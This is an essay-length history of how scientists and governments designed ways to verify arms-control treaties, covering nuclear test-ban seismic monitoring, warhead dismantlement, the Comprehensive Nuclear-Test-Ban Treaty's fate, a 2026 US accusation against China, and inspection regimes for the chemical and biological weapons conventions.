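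The effect on policy was weak. In December 1989 General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, rejected Cochran's suggestion that both navies store their tactical warheads on land, partly because nobody had found an effective way to verify it. In September 1991 President Bush ordered most of that withdrawal anyway, and Gorbachev followed a week later. Neither side verified the other's withdrawal. Each could reverse its own decision at any time, so the need for verification was lower than under a treaty, but the lack of a way to verify had not been the decisive obstacle.

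### The study of warhead dismantlement

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles required both sides to destroy the missiles but let them keep the warheads. A Reagan administration official told the Senate in 1988 that verifying the destruction of warheads would be too intrusive. Von Hippel disagreed. Since 1987, he and Roald Sagdeev, director of the Soviet Space Research Institute, had been leading a joint study between the Federation of American Scientists and a committee of the Soviet Academy. Its results were published as a book in 1990.

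The study proposed a way to confirm, without revealing a warhead's design, that it had been dismantled. Cochran and Paine (1992) drew on this work in a programme they laid out for the Senate. Each side would declare how many warheads it had, then exchange serial numbers and locations. Inspectors would record a "fingerprint" of each warhead or its sealed container so that they could recognise it when it reached the dismantling plant.

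Congress ordered the Department of Energy, which ran the American weapons laboratories, to study the question. In its report, the department did not refute the method but questioned the value of verified dismantlement when nobody knew how many warheads the Soviet Union had. This was a strong objection, because watching a rival destroy 15,000 warheads does not reveal how many it has left if the original total is uncertain by thousands.

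Fetter's contribution to the joint study described a way to partly verify how much plutonium a government had made. Most weapons plutonium came from reactors built of graphite, and neutrons gradually change trace elements in graphite. Measuring those changes shows how many neutrons the graphite absorbed over its lifetime, and therefore about how much plutonium the reactor made. Inspectors could compare the result with the government's declaration. An American government laboratory later confirmed that the method was accurate, but no arms control agreement has used it.

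Unlike the seismic project, the study never led to a demonstration, because neither government offered a warhead to dismantle. Until December 1991 the Department of Energy tried to keep its laboratory experts away from the joint workshops, because the subject was not on the administration's approved arms control agenda. At one of these workshops, in October 1991, Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested to a senior Soviet nuclear official that the Soviet Union dilute uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. Between 1993 and 2013 Russia diluted 500 tons of uranium from about 20,000 warheads, which supplied about half the fuel for American nuclear power stations. During the Clinton administration the US government changed its position and concluded that inspectors could verify dismantlement, and American and Russian weapons laboratories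 began joint work on the subject.

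## The Group of Scientific Experts and the monitoring system it designed

Verifying a complete test ban would require a worldwide network rather than three stations in Kazakhstan, with common technical standards and agreed rules for sharing data. The details had to be ready before diplomats needed them, and the seismologists in the Group of Scientific Experts had been working on them in Geneva since 1976. The group met for twenty years, and for most of that time no government was negotiating a complete ban.

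### The mandate of July 1976

Governments had sent experts to Geneva several times since 1958 to present papers on seismic monitoring. Console (2025), in *The GSE Story*, recalls that after a meeting in July 1973 two young researchers at Sweden's defence research establishment, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that occasional meetings would never lead to a working system. They wanted a permanent group with a clear mandate from governments. Sweden proposed one, and on 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva, now the Conference on Disarmament, set up the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE).

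Governments appointed the group's members, whose task was to specify a network of existing and planned stations, the communication links between them, and the centres that would process their data. Thirty states, including both superpowers and China as an observer, took part in the work behind the third report (Conference on Disarmament, 1984). The group worked by consensus, so any member could block a sentence. The main chapters contained agreed text, and the appendices summarised each country's own research without committing the other members to it.

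The mandate did not include judging whether the system would be adequate to verify a ban. The experts at Geneva in 1958 had chosen a five-kiloton threshold themselves because no government would. The GSE left such choices to governments and aimed only to "assist States in their national verification". Officials who thought a ban unverifiable and officials who thought it easy to verify could therefore both send seismologists without conceding anything. But the restriction also limited the group's work. After fifteen years, the group acknowledged in a report from the Conference on Disarmament (1991) that it had not yet addressed how to identify the source of a seismic event, a topic it called crucial for states.

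The group's mandate of August 1979 was still in force twelve years later, so members did not need a new one each time relations between the superpowers worsened. American, British and Soviet negotiators abandoned their talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1980, and the next negotiations began in 1994. Soviet experts kept coming to Geneva during those years, although for many of them they did not attend the group's technical workshops elsewhere.

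### Sweden, Norway and small arrays

Both chairmen were from Sweden, Ulf Ericsson until his death in 1982 and then Dahlman. Norway was only an observer at the conference, but Frode Ringdal of NORSAR, a Norwegian seismic research centre, was the group's scientific secretary for all twenty years.

NORSAR owed its expertise to a seismic array that the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, financed under an agreement of June 1968. The array spanned 110 kilometres of southern Norway, where the rock carries waves from Soviet tests well. The agreement allowed Norway to share the data openly. An array is a set of seismometers whose records a computer adds together, after shifting each one in time to allow for when the wave reached it. The signals then reinforce each other, while most of the background noise cancels. With 25 instruments, the signal grows 25-fold and random noise only about fivefold. The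 time shifts that best align the signals also show which direction the wave came from.

In April 1976 Carl Romney, by then at ARPA, proposed cutting the NORSAR array from 22 groups of instruments to three. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna describe in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* how the Norwegians persuaded ARPA to keep seven and used spare instruments to test an array only a few kilometres across. A single small array could estimate an event's direction from differences in when a wave reached each instrument, and its distance from the delay between the P-wave and a slower wave. In a trial with six instruments, half of the small array's locations were within 30 kilometres of those produced by the whole Nordic network, whose own error was typically 10 to 30 kilometres or more.

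NORSAR opened a full version, NORESS, in June 1985, and 84 participants from 41 countries came to a workshop for the Geneva conference that week. Ringdal and his co-authors call NORESS a game changer, though they are not neutral because they helped build these arrays. But Finland and Germany soon had similar arrays, and the treaty network later included others.

### Three technical tests

The group's first report, in 1978, proposed more than 50 stations and two levels of data. Level I was a short list of measurements for each signal, such as its arrival time and amplitude. Level II was the recorded waveform, which stations would send only on request because it took far more capacity to transmit. The group then tested its design three times.

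| | GSETT-1 | GSETT-2 | GSETT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 15 October to 14 December 1984 | 22 April to 9 June 1991 | January 1995 to early 2000 |
| Participants | 37 countries, 75 stations | 34 countries, 60 stations | 60 countries, 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations by the end |
| Data | Measurements only | Measurements and waveform segments | Continuous waveforms from primary stations, others on request |
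| Data centres | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington (Virginia) | The same three and Canberra | Arlington only |

Stations in GSETT-1 reported over the telecommunication system that national weather services use. The test showed that equipment and procedures varied too much between countries. The centres also had to work from other people's readings, without waveforms to check them against.

The political obstacle to sharing waveforms fell in July 1986, when the Soviet ambassador in Geneva proposed exchanging them routinely. The group redesigned its system around waveforms in a March 1989 report and tested it two years later.

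GSETT-2 handled far more data, but much of it was hard to use. About a fifth of the 65,000 reported wave arrivals came in after the deadline, and more than half of all arrivals could not be matched with any event. Final lists of events were generally a day or two later than the seven days planned, and a few were more than two weeks late. Half the stations were in or near Europe, so the lists contained many quarry blasts from that region and few events from Africa or South America. The four centres worked from largely the same data, but only about 40 percent of the events in the final lists appeared in the results of all four. The group decided that a treaty should have one centre.

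For GSETT-3 the group also needed a better way to decide which arrivals belonged to the same event. NORSAR had developed one in 1989. A computer covers the globe with a grid of points. For each point it calculates when waves from an event there would have reached each station, and counts how many of the reported arrivals fit. If enough fit, it lists an event, which an analyst reviews. By early 2000 the Arlington centre had published reviewed lists of 99,212 events, more than 50 a day.

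Countries paid for their own participation, but the United States paid for the centre and many of the communication links. The centre had about 50 full-time staff and cost some $30 million a year. The group therefore depended heavily on one government that wanted the work to succeed. Visiting scientists from many countries helped develop and run the centre, so other states could see how it worked.

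### From the third test to the treaty

When negotiations on the 1996 treaty began, the group could give diplomats a plan for a system that was about to start running. It presented this plan, for a test called GSETT-3, in March 1994. The treaty's 50 primary seismic stations came largely from the test, and negotiators adopted, with slight changes, the group's proposal for auxiliary stations, of which there are 120. The United States gave the centre's software to the new organisation in Vienna, where many members of the group went to work.

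Seismology was only part of the monitoring system. The treaty also provides for 80 stations that sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, 60 that listen for low-frequency sound in the atmosphere, and 11 that listen for explosions in the oceans. Few countries had experience with these methods, and nobody had run comparable international tests, yet the negotiators settled on all three networks in about two years. Evidently they did not need twenty years of preparation to agree on a network, but they did have the seismic design to copy, and underground tests were the hardest to detect and the subject of the longest disputes. They also considered satellites but rejected them as too expensive.

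The negotiators kept the GSE's division of labour. The Vienna centre can filter out events that clearly look natural, but it leaves judgements about violations to the member states. A state that suspects a test must persuade 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's council to approve an inspection of up to 1,000 square kilometres. Ringdal and colleagues expect countries without their own specialists to find this hard.

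### The network's record

On 16 August 1997, less than a year after the treaty opened for signature, the GSETT-3 system recorded a magnitude 3.5 event near Russia's old test site on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. The United States asked Russia for an explanation, and the *Washington Times* reported that American officials suspected a nuclear test. Russia said it had been a small earthquake. NORSAR told ARPA that the event was about 100 kilometres east of the island, under the Kara Sea, and that a smaller event followed four hours later in the same place, as often happens after earthquakes.

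The suspicion had some basis, because Russia had been carrying out weapons-related experiments at the site that month. In November an independent American panel concluded that the seismic event "was almost certainly not associated with the activities" there and was not nuclear. But it added that seismic data alone could not show whether the event was an earthquake or an explosion, and that the episode illustrated how hard it was to assess very small tests. Both sides of the treaty debate could cite the episode, supporters for the accurate location and opponents for the remaining doubt.

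India's tests the following May gave opponents a better example. Stations around the world recorded the explosions of 11 May, which NORSAR estimated at 15 to 20 kilotons, about a third of the yield India claimed. Two days later India announced two more, of 0.5 and 0.3 kilotons, but none of the stations intended for the treaty's network detected them. India may have exaggerated those yields too, and the network was far from complete.

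North Korea's first test, in 2006, had a yield of less than a kiloton, and a station in northern Canada later picked up radioactive gas from it. The network found no radioactive gas after the second test, leaving only seismic evidence. It detected all six of North Korea's tests, the last in 2017, but North Korea announced them and did not try to hide them, so they are weak evidence of how the network would perform against a country that carefully concealed a test.

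The experts expected to finish the network in three or four years. When ratification stalled, some governments argued for slowing the work to match the treaty's prospects. The number of certified facilities rose by only four between late 2021 and February 2026, to 307. India refused to host any, and the treaty lists India's four facilities as "to be determined".

### Why a working system did not bring the treaty into force

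The negotiators wanted every state able to make nuclear weapons to be bound before the treaty took effect. They had seen the 1993 chemical weapons treaty approach the 65 ratifications it needed without the two countries with the largest chemical arsenals. Requiring ratification by 44 named states avoided this, but let any one of them keep the treaty from taking effect. India objected to that rule and to the lack of a timetable for disarmament, issues that had little to do with seismology. India and Iran blocked consensus at Geneva, so Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3.

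In Washington, supporters of a test ban also had to show that the United States could trust its own warheads without testing them. Monitoring stations could not help with that question, and the Clinton administration turned to JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise the government under contract and can see classified data. Its 1995 panel, led by the physicist Sidney Drell, included experienced weapon designers.

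The JASON panel reported high confidence in the warheads the country planned to keep, provided the government paid for a steady programme to inspect and refurbish them. Some officials wanted the treaty to allow tests of up to about 500 tons. Most modern warheads contain a small amount of fusion fuel that boosts the first-stage explosion, and a test of that size shows whether boosting has begun. The panel agreed that such tests would be useful, but thought they would add little unless they continued indefinitely. It saw limited value in smaller tests. On 11 August 1995, days after the panel's conclusions appeared, Clinton announced that he would seek a ban on nuclear explosions of any size. He reserved the right to withdraw if an essential warhead could no longer be certified without testing.

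Unlike Bethe's panel in 1958, the JASON scientists could see the data on both sides of the argument, and most did not work for the laboratories whose claims they were assessing. They also answered a question that President Clinton had not yet decided. Clinton had other reasons to choose a zero-yield test ban, including pressure from states without nuclear weapons, but the report gave him technical grounds for overruling officials who wanted to allow small tests.

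Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997, and Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, held it up for two years. At the end of September 1999 the Republican leadership scheduled a vote within two weeks. The directors of the three weapons laboratories testified that the programme replacing nuclear tests was going well but that they could not guarantee its success. Newspapers reported that the CIA could not monitor very small Russian tests precisely enough to be sure of compliance. The American Geophysical Union and the Seismological Society of America replied that the monitoring network, once complete, could be relied on to detect and locate explosions of one kiloton or more. Sixty-two senators asked to postpone the vote, but on 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against. It needed 67 votes to pass.

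Woo and Hoell, in *Leveraging the CTBT's verification provisions for promoting entry-into-force*, call verification concerns key to the treaty's defeat in the Senate. Corden, a former US arms control official, stresses that senators also needed assurance that warheads would not deteriorate without tests. The hurried schedule and the hostility between Clinton and the Republicans also mattered, since several senators might have decided differently after full hearings, but it is hard to see where the 19 more votes the treaty needed would have come from.

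### The critics and the National Academies

The first of the critics' two serious arguments was that no monitoring system could verify a ban on explosions of any size. A country that secretly tested at a few hundred tons could check its designs and keep its experts in practice, while the United States, with its open society and cautious legal system, would obey the ban. The treaty also does not define a nuclear explosion, so a government could interpret the ban more loosely. JASON itself had found that 500-ton tests would be useful to American designers, which implied that they would be useful to Russian and Chinese designers too.

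The second argument was that, as warheads aged, small changes could accumulate until the weapons differed from the ones the United States had tested. A warhead contains plutonium, explosives and thousands of other parts, some of which engineers have to replace over time. In 1999 the computer simulations and laboratory machines meant to replace testing were years from completion, so senators had to vote on a permanent commitment before anyone knew whether the substitutes would work.

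After the vote, General John Shalikashvili, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs whom Clinton had asked to look for a way forward, requested a study from the National Academy of Sciences. Its committee, which included Garwin, Panofsky and the seismologist Paul Richards, reported in 2002. It judged that the United States could maintain its existing weapons without testing if the government funded the work properly. It also found that a finished monitoring network would identify any explosion of a kiloton or more that the tester made no special effort to hide, and that nobody could confidently hide one larger than one or two kilotons. Finally, it argued that a world without the treaty would be more dangerous for the United States than one with the treaty and some secret testing. This judgement was partly political, and readers could reject it while accepting the seismology.

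A second Academies committee updated the findings in 2012. It concluded that anyone testing in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America would have to stay below a kiloton, even in an ideal cavity, to keep the chance of detection under 10 percent. It accepted that secret tests below that level were possible. But it thought that Russia or China would need several multi-kiloton tests to trust a new type of strategic weapon beyond their past experience, and that those tests would probably be detected. Smaller tests might improve a weapon without giving its owner anything the United States could not already match.

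This answers the first argument better than a promise to catch every violation would have, but it does not refute it. A critic who cares about any violation, or who doubts American estimates of what rivals can learn, has no reason to accept a threshold of military significance. The argument about ageing weapons has weakened with time. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since September 1992, and its laboratories found no problem that required a test in their yearly assessments over the following decades.

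Both Academies reports came out when no vote on the treaty was expected. President George W. Bush opposed ratification, and President Obama supported it but never brought the treaty back to the floor.

### The accusation against China

On 30 October 2025, as President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing, the CTBTO said its network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet". Just over three months later, the United States made an accusation about an explosion so small that the network could not be sure of detecting it.

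On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, accused China of carrying out a nuclear test at Lop Nur in June 2020. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (Piotrowski, 2026) reports that DiNanno said China had muffled the explosion by decoupling and was preparing more tests of less than a kiloton. The Arms Control Association notes that he mentioned Trump's announcement immediately before making the allegation. On 17 February another official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a station in Kazakhstan that belongs to the treaty's own network had recorded the event. RBC-Ukraine reported that he saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion.

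*Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japanese foreign policy institute JIIA, sets out two statements that CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, made on the same two days. In the first he said the network had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test. In the second he disclosed the two small events. The statements are compatible, since a tremor can be too weak to show any recognisable characteristics. But the order was unfortunate, because China's ambassador in Vienna had already used the first statement to rebut the charge by the time the second appeared (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

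The size of the signal is consistent with the American account. Under the yield formula for the Balapan site in Kazakhstan, the reported magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to an explosion of roughly 5 tons in solid rock. In a cavity as effective as the one in Mississippi in 1966, which weakened the signal about 70-fold, the same magnitude would correspond to nearly 400 tons. The formula was derived from far larger explosions at a different site, so these estimates are rough. A mine blast or a minor earthquake could also produce a magnitude of 2.75.

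The coordinates that CTBTO published for the two events are about 59 kilometres apart. If they are accurate, a single explosion could account for only one of the events. But they may well be inaccurate, because the Kazakh station is nearly 900 kilometres away, and at that distance an error of three degrees in direction shifts the estimated position by about 45 kilometres.

Seismologists outside the organisation have not settled the matter either. Kitov's waveform comparisons can detect weaker signals, but identifying what caused a signal is harder than detecting it. The 2012 Academies committee had conceded that a muffled test of this size might go undetected by the network, so the alleged test is in the range where critics had always said the treaty was weakest.

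In *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* (2026), Floyd told the Geneva conference on 23 February that the network could not determine the origin of everything it recorded and "was never meant to stand alone". He suggested that governments could take voluntary steps or pay for more sensitive equipment until the treaty's inspections become available.

The United States has resumed experiments to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear tests. Its National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground on 30 September 2026, according to *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (Singh, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to the charge against China. Such explosions can improve estimates of how much of an explosion's signal a cavity hides, as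 NORSAR and American contractors found with small ones in Sweden in 2000 and 2001, but finding out what happened at Lop Nur would require going there.

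## Chemical and biological weapons: similar expert work, different outcomes

Few civilian activities look like a nuclear test, but chemical and biological weapons come from plants that look much like ordinary ones. Textile companies use the solvent thiodiglycol, which Iraq bought on the world market to make mustard gas. Equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. Verifying a ban on the misuse of such dual-use technology means finding out what people do inside a plant, which satellite pictures rarely show.

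The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned biological weapons but has no means of checking compliance. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention banned chemical weapons and created an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which can enter private factories. Scientists, often the same ones, worked on verification for both treaties.

### Biology came first

The chemist Julian Perry Robinson of the University of Sussex took part in much of this work and later wrote its history. Robinson writes in *Contribution of the Pugwash movement to the international regime* (1998) that Pugwash set up a study group on biological weapons in 1964. A year later the group decided to leave chemical weapons aside, because armies already relied on them too much for a treaty to come soon.

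The group planned trial inspections of biological laboratories. The new Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) took over the project and ran trials in several European countries. It also studied ways to detect microbes quickly. British ministers knew of the results when their government proposed a separate biological treaty in 1968.

By early 1971 the negotiating governments had decided against any serious verification. Governments had some practical evidence on biological inspections before 1972 but did not use it. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, without waiting for the Soviet Union. Robinson partly credits that decision to Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had introduced Henry Kissinger to ideas about biological arms control. The Soviet Union signed the treaty but secretly enlarged its programme, which Russia admitted in 1992.

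### What inspectors could count

Chemists had an advantage that biologists lacked, because a chemical reaction does not create or destroy elements. From 1970 to 1972 SIPRI hosted experts from both blocs who studied "phosphorus accountancy" as a check on nerve agents, as Trapp (2012), in *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, recounts. The common nerve agents contain phosphorus, so a plant's books should balance:

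unexplained phosphorus = opening stock + purchases − phosphorus in products and waste − closing stock

A tonne of the nerve agent sarin contains about 220 kilograms of phosphorus, so 22 tonnes of unaccounted-for phosphorus would be enough for 100 tonnes of sarin. If a large plant handles 10,000 tonnes of phosphorus a year and measures it to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 100 tonnes, enough for about 450 tonnes of sarin. Accounting alone therefore could not rule out diversion at such a plant.

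The negotiators instead listed particular chemicals in "schedules", according to how dangerous they were and how much civilian industry used them. *Implementation of a Treaty Banning Chemical Weapons* (Ross, Sams and Wright, 1991), a study for the US arms control agency, describes the draft rules of that year, when the tonnages for Schedules 2 and 3 were still under negotiation.

| Group | Draft rule in 1991 |
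|---|---|
| Schedule 1: warfare agents and their closest ingredients | One small facility per country, making at most a tonne a year; laboratories making 100 grams to 10 kilograms a year must declare it |
| Schedule 2: ingredients with limited civilian use | Regular inspection of plants making more than a tonne a year |
| Schedule 3: ingredients that industry uses in bulk | Possible random inspection of plants making more than 30 tonnes a year |

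Each government would declare its plants and their output. Inspectors would compare the declaration with the plant's records, equipment, stocks and shipments, and with trade statistics. They would also look for substances that should not be there. *Training on CWC Obligations for Industry*, from the Swiss government's Spiez Laboratory, gives inspectors the tasks of confirming that activities match the declaration and that no Schedule 1 chemical is present. The second check helps when the plant's records are too imprecise, because a trace of nerve agent is suspicious regardless of the recorded tonnages.

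Counting works only at plants that a government has declared. Greco (1991) noted in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* that the draft treaty covered a small fraction of existing chemical plants. Sweden proposed adding plants based on the processes they could run, regardless of what they were making at the time. The final treaty also covers other chemical plants, and it lets a member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site it suspects.

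### Plant visits and laboratory methods

Pugwash formed a chemical weapons group in 1974. Over 18 years, the group held 25 meetings with 312 people from 38 countries. Its members visited plants in West Germany in 1977, the United States in 1978, Sweden in 1979, Switzerland in 1982 and East Germany in 1987. Companies such as Shell and Bayer cooperated. Robinson considers these visits more obviously valuable than the group's papers, because company managers learned what a treaty would require of them.

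The Geneva negotiators later encouraged governments to hold their own trial inspections. Ross and colleagues analysed more than 40, at military and civilian sites. Egypt's *Report on the national trial inspection* (1990) describes one. All of these trials used inspectors from the host country, so they could not show how a company would react to foreign inspectors. Visits under a separate American-Soviet arrangement partly filled this gap. Within a year, Soviet delegations visited seven American sites, including a DuPont chemical works in New Jersey.

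Inspectors also needed laboratories whose results other governments would believe. The Finnish Pugwash group helped start a research project that Finland's foreign ministry supported. The project and a Dutch defence laboratory organised comparisons in which several laboratories analysed dirty, dilute samples of warfare agents and their breakdown products. The Finns published their methods in a series called the "blue books".

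Finland presented the thirteenth of these in September 1988, in a speech recorded in the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Four Hundred and Eighty-First Plenary Meeting* (1988). The Finns had built a prototype database and offered access to every negotiating state. They wanted laboratories to record reference data under the same conditions as real samples, so that the two could be compared directly. Samples would carry codes so that a laboratory would not know which plant they came from, which would protect companies as well as the accused state. Control samples of known content would expose a laboratory's mistakes.

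Robinson and Meselson ran the Harvard Sussex Program, which published a quarterly on the negotiations from 1988, with officials among its contributors. In the December 1990 issue, *Inspections on Request* (Cooper 1990), by a technical adviser to the British delegation, discussed how far challenge inspections should reach. The Pugwash group and SIPRI traced the worldwide production and use of thiodiglycol to compare the draft treaty's verification methods on a real chemical. Robinson was close to the work, but his claim that this study affected the treaty's lists of chemicals is specific and plausible.

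### What industry gained

Chemical companies feared that inspectors would learn their trade secrets. Greco reports a widely shared view that the chemical weapons treaty posed a greater risk to confidential information than any earlier arms control agreement. But after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, the main Western industry associations decided to support a treaty in principle and bargain over its terms. They repeated this position at a conference of governments and industry in Canberra in September 1989, and their representatives met the Geneva negotiators regularly.

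Companies gained a say in rules that would bind them anyway. The draft provided for agreements with individual plants on how inspections would work, and for a class of data that inspectors could not take off the premises. It also included "managed access", under which a site can propose another way to answer the inspectors' question without opening everything. Britain tried this at four military sites and concluded that inspectors could work effectively even where nuclear weapons were stored. The European industry federation wanted random inspections to look only for Schedule 1 chemicals, but most Western governments insisted on including Schedules 2 and 3.

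Companies also had reasons of reputation and trade to support the treaty. *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022) quotes Nikita Smidovich, a former UN weapons inspector, who thinks chemical companies accepted the treaty out of "some 'historical guilt'" about their part in chemical warfare. The treaty also restricted trade in listed chemicals with countries that stayed out, so exporters wanted their governments to join. Trapp, who later worked for the OPCW, thinks industry's support was critical to many countries' ratification.

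### VEREX

In 1991, after the Gulf War had drawn attention to Iraq's biological weapons, members of the biological treaty appointed government experts to look at verification again. The group, known as VEREX, met four times between March 1992 and September 1993 under the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth. Its mandate was to examine possible verification measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint", and it had no authority to recommend a system.

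VEREX's *Report* (1993) lists 21 measures. Twelve on the first list could take place away from the suspected site, such as declarations, satellite surveillance and monitoring of scientific publications. Nine took place on site, including interviews, audits, sampling and medical examinations of staff. The experts asked of each measure:

- how much information it would give;
- whether it could distinguish forbidden work from permitted work;
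- whether it could settle doubts about compliance;
- what it would cost;
- what it would do to research and trade secrets.

The experts agreed that no single measure could reliably show whether a state was breaking the treaty. They then examined five combinations, such as declarations with satellite pictures and inspections. Inspectors can learn from a declaration where to look and what they should find, so the two together can reveal more than either alone. But combining measures did not remove every weakness, and in some cases made weaknesses worse. The experts concluded by consensus that the measures could be useful "to varying degrees in enhancing confidence" and that some would strengthen the treaty.

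Quantities were harder to verify for biological agents. The treaty forbids agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, but a vaccine maker may have a good reason to hold a dangerous microbe. VEREX recorded that many measures would need agreed lists of agents and quantities, which were difficult to draw up. Living agents also multiply. With enough food and space, a bacterium that divides every half hour multiplies about a millionfold in ten hours, so a permitted milligram could become a kilogram overnight. Inspectors would therefore learn little from counting stocks.

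Biological weapons work does leave some evidence that inspectors can count. In 1995 UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mix that feeds bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. Iraq then admitted that it had made biological weapons. But the Security Council had imposed those inspections on a defeated country, and few governments would accept similar ones voluntarily.

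VEREX also heard about two trial inspections, one by Dutch and Canadian officials at a large vaccine plant and one by British officials at a small-scale pharmaceutical plant. All three governments reported that the inspectors' access had not compromised trade secrets. VEREX still left the protection of commercial information for later study.

### The protocol and the American rejection

In 1994 the treaty's members set up the Ad Hoc Group to draft a legally binding agreement. Its mandate called for measures that were reliable, cost-effective and as unintrusive as possible (reproduced in Dando and Whitby, 2025). The group began work in 1995 and held 24 sessions. By 2001 its draft still had more than 1,000 passages in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. Tóth, who again presided, then offered a compromise built on declarations, site visits and investigations of suspected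 violations.

On 23 and 24 July 2001, speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states supported the compromise as the basis for a decision, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it, and the talks collapsed.

The main American objection was that the protocol would not catch cheats. Edward Lacey of the State Department had told Congress that month that the treaty was "inherently difficult to verify" and that only national intelligence could detect cheating, according to the department's news service (International Information Programs, 2001). Lacey had also led the American team at VEREX, according to a government fact sheet from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1993). His testimony did not contradict VEREX, which had said that some measures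 could increase confidence but not that they would detect violations.

Critics also worried about false assurance. Suppose officials think there is a 10 percent chance that a plant is making weapons, and a visit would catch such a plant one time in five. If the visitors find nothing, the chance falls only to about 8 percent. If a visit would catch it nine times in ten, the chance falls to about 1 percent. A clean report from a weak inspection is weak evidence that a plant is harmless, but politicians might treat it as proof.

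Revill and colleagues, two of whom had been diplomats at the talks, report that Washington also worried about exposing its defensive biological research, while drug and biotechnology companies feared for their trade secrets. Another dispute was over export controls, which Mahley called a "lightning rod" for disagreement about the purpose of the talks. Some members wanted the treaty to secure easier access to biological technology.

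James Leonard, a former American ambassador to the disarmament talks, told the same House hearing that the protocol was imperfect but would still make the United States safer. It would make cheating harder even if visits could not prove innocence, because a cheating state would have to file a false declaration, keep its staff and records consistent with it, and risk an investigation. The probability example assumes that only a visit can expose a cheat, but intelligence from other sources could also contradict a false declaration.

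The American objection was sound against the claim that the protocol would reliably detect cheating, but it did not show that having no protocol was better. Opponents judged visits by whether they would find weapons, while supporters judged them by whether they would make cheating harder.

The protocol might not have passed even without the American rejection. In May 2001 China, Iran, Pakistan and four other states had asked to return to the older draft with its bracketed passages. Revill and colleagues add that other major powers shared some American concerns, and that most Western governments had already stopped using the word "verification".

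### Whether expertise made the difference

British Pugwash writes that the conferences have been widely credited with laying the foundations of both treaties. Robinson, who spent decades on the work, is more cautious. He thinks industry would possibly have joined the chemical negotiations without Pugwash, but more slowly and with more friction, and he finds it "hard to imagine that there was no influence at all".

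| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Unofficial trials | Pugwash plant visits in five countries, 1977-87 | SIPRI trials in the 1960s |
| Government trial inspections | More than 40 by 1991 | Two reported to VEREX by 1993 |
| What inspectors can check | Tonnages of listed chemicals and the absence of warfare agents | Equipment, records and staff, while amounts prove little |
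| Industry | Supported a treaty and bargained over its terms | Opposed routine inspections |
| United States | Wanted the larger Soviet stocks destroyed | Had no biological weapons to trade, but had defensive research to protect |

Good technical work was not enough for the biological protocol to succeed. The Pugwash group that had advised the chemical negotiators also held workshops for the biological negotiators and kept up contacts with industry. But the expert work on biological weapons did not match the work on chemical weapons. The biological trials stopped in the early 1970s, when no verification talks were under way, and VEREX had to start again twenty years later with little practical evidence. More trials might have reassured some drug companies.

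More trials probably would not have changed the result for biological weapons, because the two existing trials had already found that trade secrets were safe and the companies remained opposed. Drug companies did not share the chemical industry's history, and they could expect to keep their markets without a protocol. The US government's incentives also differed between the two cases. Part of its chemical stockpile was obsolete, and in 1990 it agreed with the Soviet Union to stop production and begin destroying most stocks without waiting for the Chemical Weapons Convention (FAS has published the text of the agreement).

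Two cases cannot separate these causes, particularly since the causes are connected. A list of chemicals limits what inspectors need to see, which makes companies more willing to accept inspections, and their acceptance makes ratification easier. Experts drew up much of that list and the methods for checking it. They gave governments that wanted a chemical treaty a workable one, but they could not make biological material countable or create the political interest that was missing.

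### Both treaties in 2026

OPCW inspectors carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2014 to 2019, according to *Lessons learned from the CWC* (2020) by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. They also verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles, which the United States completed last, in 2023. The Chemical Weapons Convention's worst problems now involve amounts too small to count. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026) reported that Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories in July 2026, accusing them of helping to develop the Novichok nerve agent used in a 2018 attack in England and a chemical believed to have killed the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. The attackers in England carried their Novichok in a perfume bottle, an amount that inspections of industrial tonnages could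 not have found.

The biological treaty still has no inspectors, and specialists from India, Canada, Russia and the United States gave UNIDIR (2024) different answers about what verifying it would mean. Revill and colleagues recommend a new VEREX to consider newer tools, such as tracing a microbe's origin from its genes. They also want a permanent process for reviewing new science, since the treaty had only three support staff in 2022. Pugwash restarted its own working group in October 2025, and more than 75 people attended the first meeting (Pugwash, 2025).

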